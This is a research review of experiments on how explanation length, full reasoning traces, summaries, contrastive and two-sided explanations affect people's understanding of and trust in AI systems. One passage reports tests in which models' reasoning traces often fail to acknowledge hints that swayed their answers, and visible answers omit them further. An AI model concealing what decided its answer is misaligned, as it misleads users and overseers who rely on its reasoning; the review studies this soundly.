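In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a medium amount of detail did not work best, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Seventeen people listened to songs chosen by a music recommender and read explanations on paper. The researchers varied how much of the system the explanations covered (completeness) and how accurately they described it (soundness). After each song, the researchers asked participants why the system had chosen it, and they scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10.

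People with the most complete and accurate explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding, and most of them also trusted the explanations more than other participants did. Most people with medium explanations scored near the bottom. People who got accurate detail about how the system chose each song, but no fuller account of the whole system, also understood little. The more accurate versions prompted over twice as many questions and expressions of uncertainty.

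Each group had only four or five people, so these results only suggest that more detail sometimes helps. The sessions lasted up to two hours, and a researcher kept asking questions, so participants had far more reason to study the explanations than most chatbot users do. Kulesza and colleagues also measured trust in the explanations, not in the recommendations.

A 2026 experiment, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, suggests that the way detail appears also matters. People who got detailed text all at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who got summaries. When the same detail appeared step by step, people took in much more of it and found it about as easy to handle as a summary.

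### Longer explanations take longer to check

Two experiments measured how long people take when they have to use an explanation rather than just read it. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people to judge recommendations of food or medicine for aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Each explanation was a list of rules, such as which foods an alien likes when it is raining, and participants checked whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

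In the part of the study that varied length, the lists had 2, 6 or 10 lines. People took 3 to 4 seconds longer for each extra line, or nearly half a minute longer with 10 lines than with 2. They also liked the longer lists less.

The paper's figures suggest that longer explanations reduced accuracy, although it concludes that length had little effect. It says the accuracy results come from a logistic regression, in which case the coefficients would imply a tiny change. With this many participants, a change that small could not have produced such low p values. The figures make sense only as changes in the share of correct answers. Read that way, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for food and 14 for medicine when explanations went from two lines to ten.

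The follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), did not find this drop. The team recruited 900 people and added two tasks, predicting the system's recommendation and working out whether a change in the situation would alter the result. Lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9 seconds and had no significant effect on accuracy.

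Participants in both studies were told to put accuracy before speed, so they could make up for a longer explanation by taking more time. Someone supervising a moving vehicle may not have that time, and someone reading a chatbot's answer may not bother to take it. Neither study measured trust, but both papers cite Bussone and colleagues (2015), who studied software that helps doctors make decisions. They found that very detailed explanations raised trust but also led to over-reliance, while short explanations or none prevented over-reliance but lowered trust.

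In the study by Lage and colleagues, each new concept in an explanation slowed readers by about 6 seconds, as much as five or six extra lines did. Readers could probably skip lines that did not apply to their case, but they had to work through every new concept to reach the answer.

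## What happens when people read a model's full reasoning?

Reasoning traces are the longest explanations now in common use, though many chatbots show only summaries of them. Fernandes and colleagues compared full traces, summaries, and answers alone. They found that people who saw full traces trusted the AI more but solved fewer problems than people who saw only its answers.

### Ten logic problems with an AI's help

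The 559 participants each worked on ten LSAT-style reasoning problems with a chatbot open beside the questions. They had to consult it at least once per problem and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. Of the participants, 187 saw only the chatbot's answers, 189 saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and 183 saw its full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems that the chatbot got right only half the time, but did not tell participants this.

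After each problem, people rated their confidence in their own answer. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved and filled in questionnaires about the AI and their experience using it.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average confidence in own answers | 80.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
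| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Area under the curve | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

People who saw the model's full reasoning solved significantly fewer problems than those who saw a summary or only the answers, by about half a standard deviation. The summary group did about as well as the answer-only group. Full reasoning and summaries both raised trust by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted that both would improve people's scores, but neither did.

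Everyone overestimated their score, and the full-trace group did so most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group. The two groups' estimates were almost identical, so the traces did not make people more confident in their own answers. The full-trace group overestimated more because they did worse and did not notice.

The Brier scores have the same explanation. If everyone had been 81% confident in every answer, the drop from 6.18 to 5.46 would have raised the Brier score by about 0.045, which is most of the actual 0.053 difference. All three groups scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

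Discrimination was poor in every group and did not differ significantly between groups. People's final estimates of their scores were almost unrelated to their real scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10. Those who reported planning and checking their thinking more carefully were more confident and overestimated their scores slightly more.

All these figures concern people's confidence in their own answers. The two groups that saw reasoning also rated their confidence in the model's answers, at 77.9 out of 100 with full traces and 76.5 with summaries. The model was right only half the time, so this looks like serious overtrust. But the answer-only group was not asked this question, so it is unclear whether seeing the reasoning caused the overtrust.

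### Was length to blame?

The experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because the full-trace group also used a different model. GPT-5 shows only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that shows all of its reasoning, for the full traces. Both models had solved five of the ten problems correctly before the experiment, but they may have differed in how clearly they wrote or how well they handled follow-up questions.

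Another difference is the button that revealed the model's answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped by giving people time to form their own answer first. But it may also have led some people to guess from a long trace without ever revealing the answer, and the paper does not report how often people pressed it.

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. It shows that a summary can raise trust without improving performance. No group worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot helped anyone.

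People probably skimmed many of the full traces. The full-trace group had the most to read, but its sessions averaged 51 minutes, compared with 59 for the summary group. The answer-only group averaged 43 minutes, partly because it had fewer questions to answer. Skimming could also explain why the full-trace group did not report a significantly higher workload.

People's comments were consistent with these results. About 35% of the full-trace group described mostly accepting the AI's answers, compared with 28% of the summary group, though that difference could be due to chance. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the traces a burden. One person called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the model's.

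### Enjoyment and overestimation

People who saw reasoning enjoyed the chatbot more. On a scale from −3 to 3 for qualities such as interest and excitement, it was rated 1.32 with full traces, 1.31 with summaries and 0.73 with answers alone. *Watching AI Think* (2026) similarly reports that users seeking personal support or advice described a chatbot with no visible thinking as impersonal and less engaging.

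Fernandes and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether enjoyment or trust could explain the extra overestimation. This kind of analysis multiplies the trace's effect on enjoyment by the link between enjoyment and overestimation, then does the same for trust. Whatever remains is the direct effect. In standard deviations, the figures for full traces are roughly:

$$\underbrace{0.34}_{\text{total}} \approx \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.45 \times 0.15}_{\text{through enjoyment}} + \underbrace{0.26 \times 0.09}_{\text{through trust}}$$

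The path through enjoyment was significant and the path through trust was not, but enjoyment accounted for only about a fifth of the total. Trust and enjoyment were also closely correlated (0.65), which makes them hard to separate. When the researchers left enjoyment out of the analysis, the path through trust became significant.

The researchers think people took a pleasant interaction as a sign that they were doing well. If so, people who saw reasoning should have estimated their scores higher, but the three groups' estimates did not differ significantly. Overestimation is the estimate minus the real score, so enjoyment could instead be linked to it through lower scores. For example, people who let the AI do the work may have enjoyed the task more and solved fewer problems. The summary group did not overestimate significantly more than the answer-only group, so its result needs little explanation.

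### Raw traces are hard to follow

Reading a raw trace carefully seems to be hard work. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 100 people to rate the reasoning behind five answers to questions about dates, such as where someone worked while also employed at a university. Four groups of 25 each saw one kind of reasoning. The first read raw traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The second read summaries of those traces and the third read explanations of them, both written by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth read short, correct traces that a simple program had built from the relevant facts.

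| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation of trace | Program-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The reasoning helped me understand why" | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Raw traces averaged 3.39 for interpretability and 4.59 for workload across all the questions. Bhambri and colleagues tested only the difference between raw and program-built traces, which was significant on every measure. The gap between raw traces and summaries is nearly as large on most measures.

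In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who saw full traces reported less frustration than people who saw only answers (29.7 versus 38.2 out of 100), though the paper reports no test of that difference. The most likely reason for the contrast is that someone solving a logic problem can ignore most of a trace, while someone rating the trace has to read it.

The study did not test whether people could use the reasoning to catch a wrong answer.

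### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

Reading a trace might be worth the effort if it exposed the model's mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a step-by-step argument and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half the verdicts contradicted human annotators' label for the situation. Some arguments had no planted errors, and the rest had a missing step, a contradiction or a made-up detail. The arguments were tidy explanations written on request, so they were probably easier to check than raw traces.

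Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error: verdict right | Reported an error: verdict wrong | Trust: verdict right | Trust: verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
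| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Made-up detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Trust depended more on the verdict than on the reasoning. People trusted a model that reached the right verdict using a made-up detail (3.02) more than one that reached the wrong verdict through clean reasoning (1.97). Across the whole study, agreement and trust correlated at 0.82. This may be reasonable, because a wrong verdict is a good reason to doubt that a system will get similar cases right.

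Park and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a verdict are less likely to examine the reasoning behind it. Their figures only partly support this, because when the verdict was wrong, people reported more errors even in reasoning that had none.

D-prime allows for that, and is calculated here from the shares of flawed and clean arguments that people reported as flawed. For missing steps it is about 1.3 when the verdict was right and 0.6 when it was wrong. For contradictions the figures are 1.9 and 1.5, and for made-up details 1.8 and 1.4. These estimates are rough, since the 4% in the table represents only a handful of people. They suggest disagreement made people more likely to report an error but no better at telling flawed reasoning from clean. But clean reasoning towards a wrong verdict may still contain something questionable, so some of the 27% may have been right to report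 a flaw.

Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot. Averaged over right and wrong verdicts, 39% of people reported an error when a step was missing, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for made-up details. Some readers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. But Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check reasoning from six models, and missing steps were also the most common fault it found, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning.

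People who missed a planted error of any kind trusted the model about as much as people who read reasoning without one (3.12 compared with 3.23). Those who noticed an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Everyone in the study had to say whether there was an error, so ordinary readers, who aren't asked to look for one, would probably miss more.

Confident wording reduced the share of people who reported errors from 47.0% with neutral wording to 40.5%, while trust stayed at 2.70. Those percentages seem to include arguments without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

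### Does the layout of the reasoning matter?

Better organisation might make errors easier to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for GPT-5's reasoning about maths, facts and logic, using 50 people recruited through university classes. All the original answers were right, and the researchers planted one error in each of 42 traces. When looking for errors, each participant checked the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

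| Format | Preferred overall | Found the planted error | False alarms | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.66 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
| Majority vote of five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |
| Template from earlier problems | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.08 |

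Plain steps did best on every measure except overall preference. Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred a different format from the one that helped them most, but only 13 people chose the plan, compared with 11 who chose plain steps. The false-alarm rates are also based on very few judgements. The lowest and highest rates are consistent with 2 errors out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

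The gap in finding errors between plain steps and a plan followed by steps is much larger and probably reflects a real difference between the traces. The plan might cause it by giving readers more to search through, but each format used its own prompt, so the traces also differed in length, wording and detail. The low figure for templates is harder to interpret because that format had errors planted in the factual questions, and most of the others did not.

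### Sounding certain

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that people noticed flawed reasoning, but a single sentence about the model's certainty affected them at least as much. Their 68 participants each checked six factual claims with a model's help. Half the explanations contained a planted mistake. In one example, the model correctly answered that Miami is not on the West Coast, but its reasoning began by placing Miami in California. A third of the explanations ended with a statement that the model was confident in its reasoning, a third with one that it was unsure, and a third with neither.

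| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| Model stated that it was confident | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No statement | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Model stated that it was unsure | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

The statements of certainty were unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound, but they changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for a real mistake. Most people accepted the answer even when the reasoning was flawed, perhaps because many of them already knew it. Flawed reasoning is often a good warning of a wrong answer, but the model's answers in this experiment seem to have been right throughout, so people who rejected one because of its reasoning would have been wrong.

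Sun and colleagues also varied when people saw the reasoning. One group saw it with the answer, another after a short delay and a third only on pressing a button. The timing made no significant difference, but with 22 or 23 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. The paper also states that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing no reasoning, but the experiment cannot support that claim because all three groups had reasoning available.

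### Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

To test whether a model's reasoning trace reveals what determined its answer, researchers often add a hint to the question and, if the hint influences the answer, check whether the trace acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test of 12 open-weight models. Their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

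People can miss more when the trace is hidden. In a similar test in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a misleading hint swayed the model in some cases. In 55.4% of those cases, the trace mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. A person who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of those cases.

Readers can also misjudge how a model uses its own text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people reasoning traces for simple maths problems, with one sentence marked, and asked which of four earlier sentences would change the marked one if removed. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

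In one example, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although an earlier sentence that gave the sprint's length was the more obvious choice. Without that remark, the model's next sentence would have begun "So first, maybe I should find". That looks more like a change in phrasing than in the maths. The 29% may therefore understate how well people understand the argument in a trace, even if they cannot tell which words influenced the model.

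Correct reasoning and correct answers also don't always go together. Bhambri and colleagues trained small models on right answers paired with either correct or deliberately wrong reasoning traces. On questions about dates, one model answered 63.9% correctly after training on wrong traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. On a different set of questions, correct traces worked better. These models were far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

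If a model's reasoning trace leaves out something that decided its answer, how much the omission matters depends on whether the reader can check the argument. A valid proof is valid however the model arrived at it. But a person who asks a model which medicine to take usually cannot verify every step, and may trust the recommendation because the reasoning looks careful. That trust then has little to do with whether the recommendation is right.

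## Do contrastive or two-sided explanations help people judge?

A contrastive explanation tries to answer only the question a person has in mind, which is why the system took one action rather than a particular alternative (the foil). In Winikoff's experiment, people trusted a robot and a drone more after reading contrastive explanations than after reading full ones. Contrastive explanations may also improve understanding, though the evidence is mixed. No experiment has yet shown that they help people tell a system's right actions from its wrong ones. Two-sided explanations lead people to accept fewer wrong answers than one-sided explanations do, but also fewer right ones.

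### Why contrast should help

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews how people explain things to each other and argues that why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why a robot turned left usually wants to know why it turned left instead of doing what they expected.

Miller illustrates this with software that identifies small creatures in photographs by their features. These are three rows of the simplified table it works from:

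| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |

A full explanation of why a photograph shows a fly would list all five features. If someone asks why it is a fly instead of a bee, the missing stinger and the number of wings are enough. If they ask why it is a fly instead of a beetle, only the number of eyes matters. The two short answers have no features in common, so neither answers the other question.

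People can also ask why two actual events differed, such as why a car braked at one crossing but not at the one before. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives this kind of question its own formal definition. The experiments below all deal with the other kind, in which the alternative never happened.

### Answering the wrong question

When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". That explains why he robbed banks instead of other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives a similar example about a man who opened a window because he was hot. His answer doesn't help someone who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioner instead, since being hot is a reason to do either.

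*Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) reports an experiment on how people work out the foil, which is the alternative a questioner has in mind. Two hundred people, split into four groups, read the same 15 short scenes. In one scene, Sally opens a window. The first group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. The second group did not know what Sally had done and chose what could happen next. The third group chose the alternative closest to what she did, and the fourth group chose what could have happened instead.

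The first group's choices correlated more strongly with the fourth group's (0.82) than with the second's (0.58) or the third's (0.62). People therefore seem to work out the foil by looking back from what happened.

Four language models did the same task. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral 7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5 7B's in 5. Guessing would match in about 5. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason first, and newer ones may do better. But a system that picks the wrong foil a third of the time would often fail to answer the person's question. A full explanation is safer in this respect because it probably includes the reason the person wants.

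### Three kinds of explanation that people confuse

Researchers use the word "contrastive" loosely. The table shows three different explanations that a delivery robot might give for taking a side street.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | I took the side street instead of the main road because roadworks had closed the main road. |
| Counterfactual | If the main road had been open, I would have taken it. |
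| Two-sided | The side street is open, which favours it. It is also narrow and often blocked by parked vans, which counts against it. |

Unlike a contrastive explanation, a counterfactual one describes a change that would have produced the other outcome. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, note that the two are hard to separate when there are only two possible outcomes. With more options, the difference can matter a good deal. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023) points out that a counterfactual explanation of a delivery route might propose changing the distance between two places, which nobody can do.

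Two-sided explanations can include everything the two options share, so they are often longer than one-sided explanations.

### Robot routes

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate seven kinds of explanation for a robot's route across a grid. To keep explanations short, their software can describe only the critical squares, where the best and worst moves lead to clearly different results. In their worked example, the robot moves as intended 90% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. From one square, the expected distance still to travel after each move is

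$$\text{east: } 0.9 \times 5.555 + 0.1 \times 6.666 \approx 5.67 \qquad \text{south: } 0.9 \times 9.999 + 0.1 \times 6.666 \approx 9.67$$

The gap of four squares makes this a critical square. The software can then add that the robot moved east because that led to the shortest route, or to the most flexible one.

People understood and trusted an explanation more when it gave the shortest route as the reason than when it only stated the move. Giving flexibility as the reason improved understanding but hardly changed trust. Leaving out the less important squares saved time but lowered both understanding and trust, and 57.7% of people preferred to see every move, while 26.3% preferred only the critical ones. The paper contradicts itself about the version that combined all these features. It reports in the detailed results that this version did not increase understanding as expected, but in the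 summary below them that contrastive explanations did.

The explanations never named the move the robot had rejected, so this is only an indirect test of contrast. Chen and colleagues also analysed all 2,100 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes their significance tests unreliable. Every route was the best one available, so the study could not show whether any explanation would help someone notice a bad route. Omeiza and colleagues' experiment with car passengers, described earlier, also found that better understanding did not directly increase trust.

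### A driving agent and the road not taken

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used three simulated driving agents, each trained with a different weighting of rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four clips of an agent, then judged which of two of these rewards it had learned to favour more.

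One kind of explanation was a video in which a red rectangle showed where the car would have gone if it had taken its second-best action. Another was a bar chart of how much each reward had contributed to the action the car took. The third combined the two. In the first experiment, 115 people each saw one kind or none. In the second, 49 people saw all three.

| | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment |
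|---|---|---|
| Clips with no explanation | 31% | not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Bar chart | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination worked best in both experiments, but 26 of the 49 people in the second experiment ranked it last, and one called it "too confusing for me". In the same experiment, 28 people ranked the video of the alternative first, although it had the lowest score. People's confidence was about 4 out of 5 whatever they saw, so those who did better seem not to have noticed.

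The other scores are oddly low. The paper reports that the video and the bar chart each did better than chance on their own. But if each question had only two rewards to choose from, guessing would give about 50%, and neither did better than that.

On its own, the bar chart covered only the action the agent took, but in the combined version it also covered the rejected action. The improvement may therefore have come from seeing the reasons for both actions side by side, which is closer to what Miller means by a contrastive explanation than a video of what would have happened is. An experiment that showed both sets of bars without the video could test this.

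### Counterfactual explanations of house prices

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation. Their 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, and another saw scores for how much each feature of the house had affected the AI's prediction. The other two groups saw what would have to change for the AI to predict a price €50,000 lower. The "point" version gave a single set of values, such as an exact living area, while the "interval" version gave a range for each feature.

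Only people who saw intervals made significantly better price estimates than people who saw no explanation. Later, when participants could let the AI estimate a price or do it themselves, only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. That difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior, but they found no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation. The advantage of point counterfactuals over no explanation was close to significant (p = 0.079), so the real gap between points and intervals may be small.

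Better estimates do not necessarily mean better understanding. The AI was generally more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them stay closer to its prediction would have improved their estimates. No group was significantly better than another at guessing what the AI would predict for a new house, or at estimating prices without first seeing its prediction. The researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the interval group's greater reliance on it, though probably sensible in this experiment, might have been just as great with a worse AI.

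Two studies of game-playing and other trained agents show again that people's opinions of an explanation do not reliably indicate how useful it is. In *ACTER* (2024), people rated counterfactual explanations of an agent's failures above the alternative on every measure of quality, but the explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), people found counterfactual images unsatisfying, yet the images helped them understand what agents were doing, though not choose the right agent for a task.

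### Contrast with the person's likely answer

Buçinca and colleagues designed contrastive explanations that compared the AI's recommendation with the answer most people were likely to give, as predicted by software. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the software predicted that most people would choose resistance training. The AI recommended pilates and explained that it does more for flexibility, but that resistance training may build more muscle. The ordinary one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including that it suited her fitness level and her liking for groups.

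The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The table gives average scores, adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions. "Followed wrong advice" is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people chose.

| | Correct with help | Followed wrong advice | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
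| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with person's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |
| Contrast with random exercise | not given | 54% | 41% |
| No AI | not given | | 32% |

People learned more from a contrast with the predicted answer than from a one-sided explanation (p = 0.02). The gain was less than half a question out of five, and the researchers measured it within the same session, so nobody knows how long it lasts. It is still the best evidence that the content of a contrastive explanation can teach people. The advantage over a contrast with a randomly chosen alternative was smaller and not quite significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because most of the seven exercises would have suited each person to some extent.

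When the software used people's own answers as the foil, they learned no more than people who saw a predicted answer, and not significantly more than those who read one-sided explanations. This fits the theory badly. If the foil matters so much, these participants should have learned the most, because the software could not guess their answers wrong. They also felt less competent and less free to choose. Being told why your own answer is worse is probably less pleasant than reading about a mistake that "many people" make.

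Contrastive explanations did not help people resist wrong advice, but the experiment was unlikely to show such a benefit. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the most common human mistake and compared it with the second most common, so the explanation never mentioned the right answer. A doctor's software might often make the opposite kind of mistake, recommending an unusual treatment when the standard one is right. A contrastive explanation would then at least show the doctor the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing this.

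### Arguments for and against a claim

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested two-sided explanations on fact-checking. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) explained why each claim was true or false and was right 78% of the time. For the two-sided version, it wrote one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false, but gave no verdict.

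The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right and claims where it was wrong. The last column is d-prime, calculated for this report from how often each group agreed with ChatGPT's one-sided verdict in each case.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
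| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |

Two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right. Both changes were significant. Reading both sides made people less likely to agree with ChatGPT, but their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, measured by d-prime, stayed almost the same.

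The reason seems to be that ChatGPT could write a good argument for either side. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The paragraph against it correctly put Torre fifth, while the paragraph in favour repeated that he ranks third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader without the passages could not tell which ranking was made up. In other cases ChatGPT failed to argue for the wrong side, so both paragraphs supported the claim or both rejected it. That gave readers a useful hint, which a model that follows instructions more reliably might not give.

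Whether two-sided explanations help overall depends on how often the model is right. If $p$ is the share of claims it gets right, and people respond as they did here, one-sided explanations leave them more accurate when

$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) > 0.73p + 0.56(1-p)$$

which is true when $p$ is above 0.6. ChatGPT was already well above that on these deliberately difficult claims, and current models are more accurate still. Wikipedia passages did about as well as two-sided explanations where ChatGPT was wrong and somewhat better where it was right, although people took 2.5 minutes to check each claim with passages, compared with 1 minute for a one-sided explanation.

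### Arguments for and against a physics answer

Palod and colleagues make the stronger claim that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They used problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Their participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough maths and science to follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgement.

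Five groups of 25 people saw the answer alone, the answer with R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided one. The two-sided explanation could have up to 250 words on each side, twice the limit for the one-sided explanation.

The paper reports precision ($P$), the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall ($R$), the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, these are enough to work out the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

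$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

For two-sided explanations this is 0.677 × 0.409 / 0.591, or about 47%. The table gives every group's results, again with d-prime calculated from the averages. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements correct | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
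| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary of trace | 64.6% | 52% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.32 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.46 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

The paper also directly reports how often participants accepted wrong answers. Those figures are within about a point of the ones here, though they appear to come from a slightly different set of participants.

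Two of the paper's main claims do not fit these numbers. One is that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation. By the paper's measure, the group with no explanation had the most false trust, at 47.3%. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that people with little knowledge of the subject could not judge an answer without an explanation. That is probably true, but it means the explanations helped them. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2.

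People who read traces were correct as often as people who read two-sided explanations, 60.4% of the time, and had a slightly higher d-prime. This conflicts with the other claim, that only two-sided explanations improved discrimination. Two-sided explanations were the only kind that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones, but this advantage may be due to chance. By the paper's direct count, people accepted about 45 of 96 wrong answers with two-sided explanations and 52 of 96 with the answer alone. If the explanations made no difference, a gap of seven or more would occur about 30% of the time, and the paper reports no significance tests.

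The results for people with different levels of knowledge are even less certain. When people thought they might solve the problem given time, two-sided explanations did best (64.0% of judgements correct, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone). When people could not solve it at all, traces did slightly better. When people said they knew the answer immediately, two-sided explanations did worst (61.5%, compared with 80.0% for the answer alone). The two-sided explanations may have made these people doubt themselves, but this group made few of the judgements.

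An example in the paper shows how this could happen. R1 had solved an integral correctly, but the model writing the explanation still had to argue that the answer might be wrong. It listed mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that R1 had made any of them. A reader who doesn't know how to solve the integral can't tell such a list from a real objection.

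If two-sided explanations mainly make people more cautious, they are worth using where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. Based on Si and colleagues' figures for one-sided and two-sided explanations, switching to two-sided ones with a model that is right 95% of the time would stop people accepting about 10 wrong answers in every 1,000 claims but make them reject about 133 more right ones. For the switch to be worthwhile, accepting a wrong answer would have to be roughly 13 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

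## Why can extra length move trust without improving judgement?

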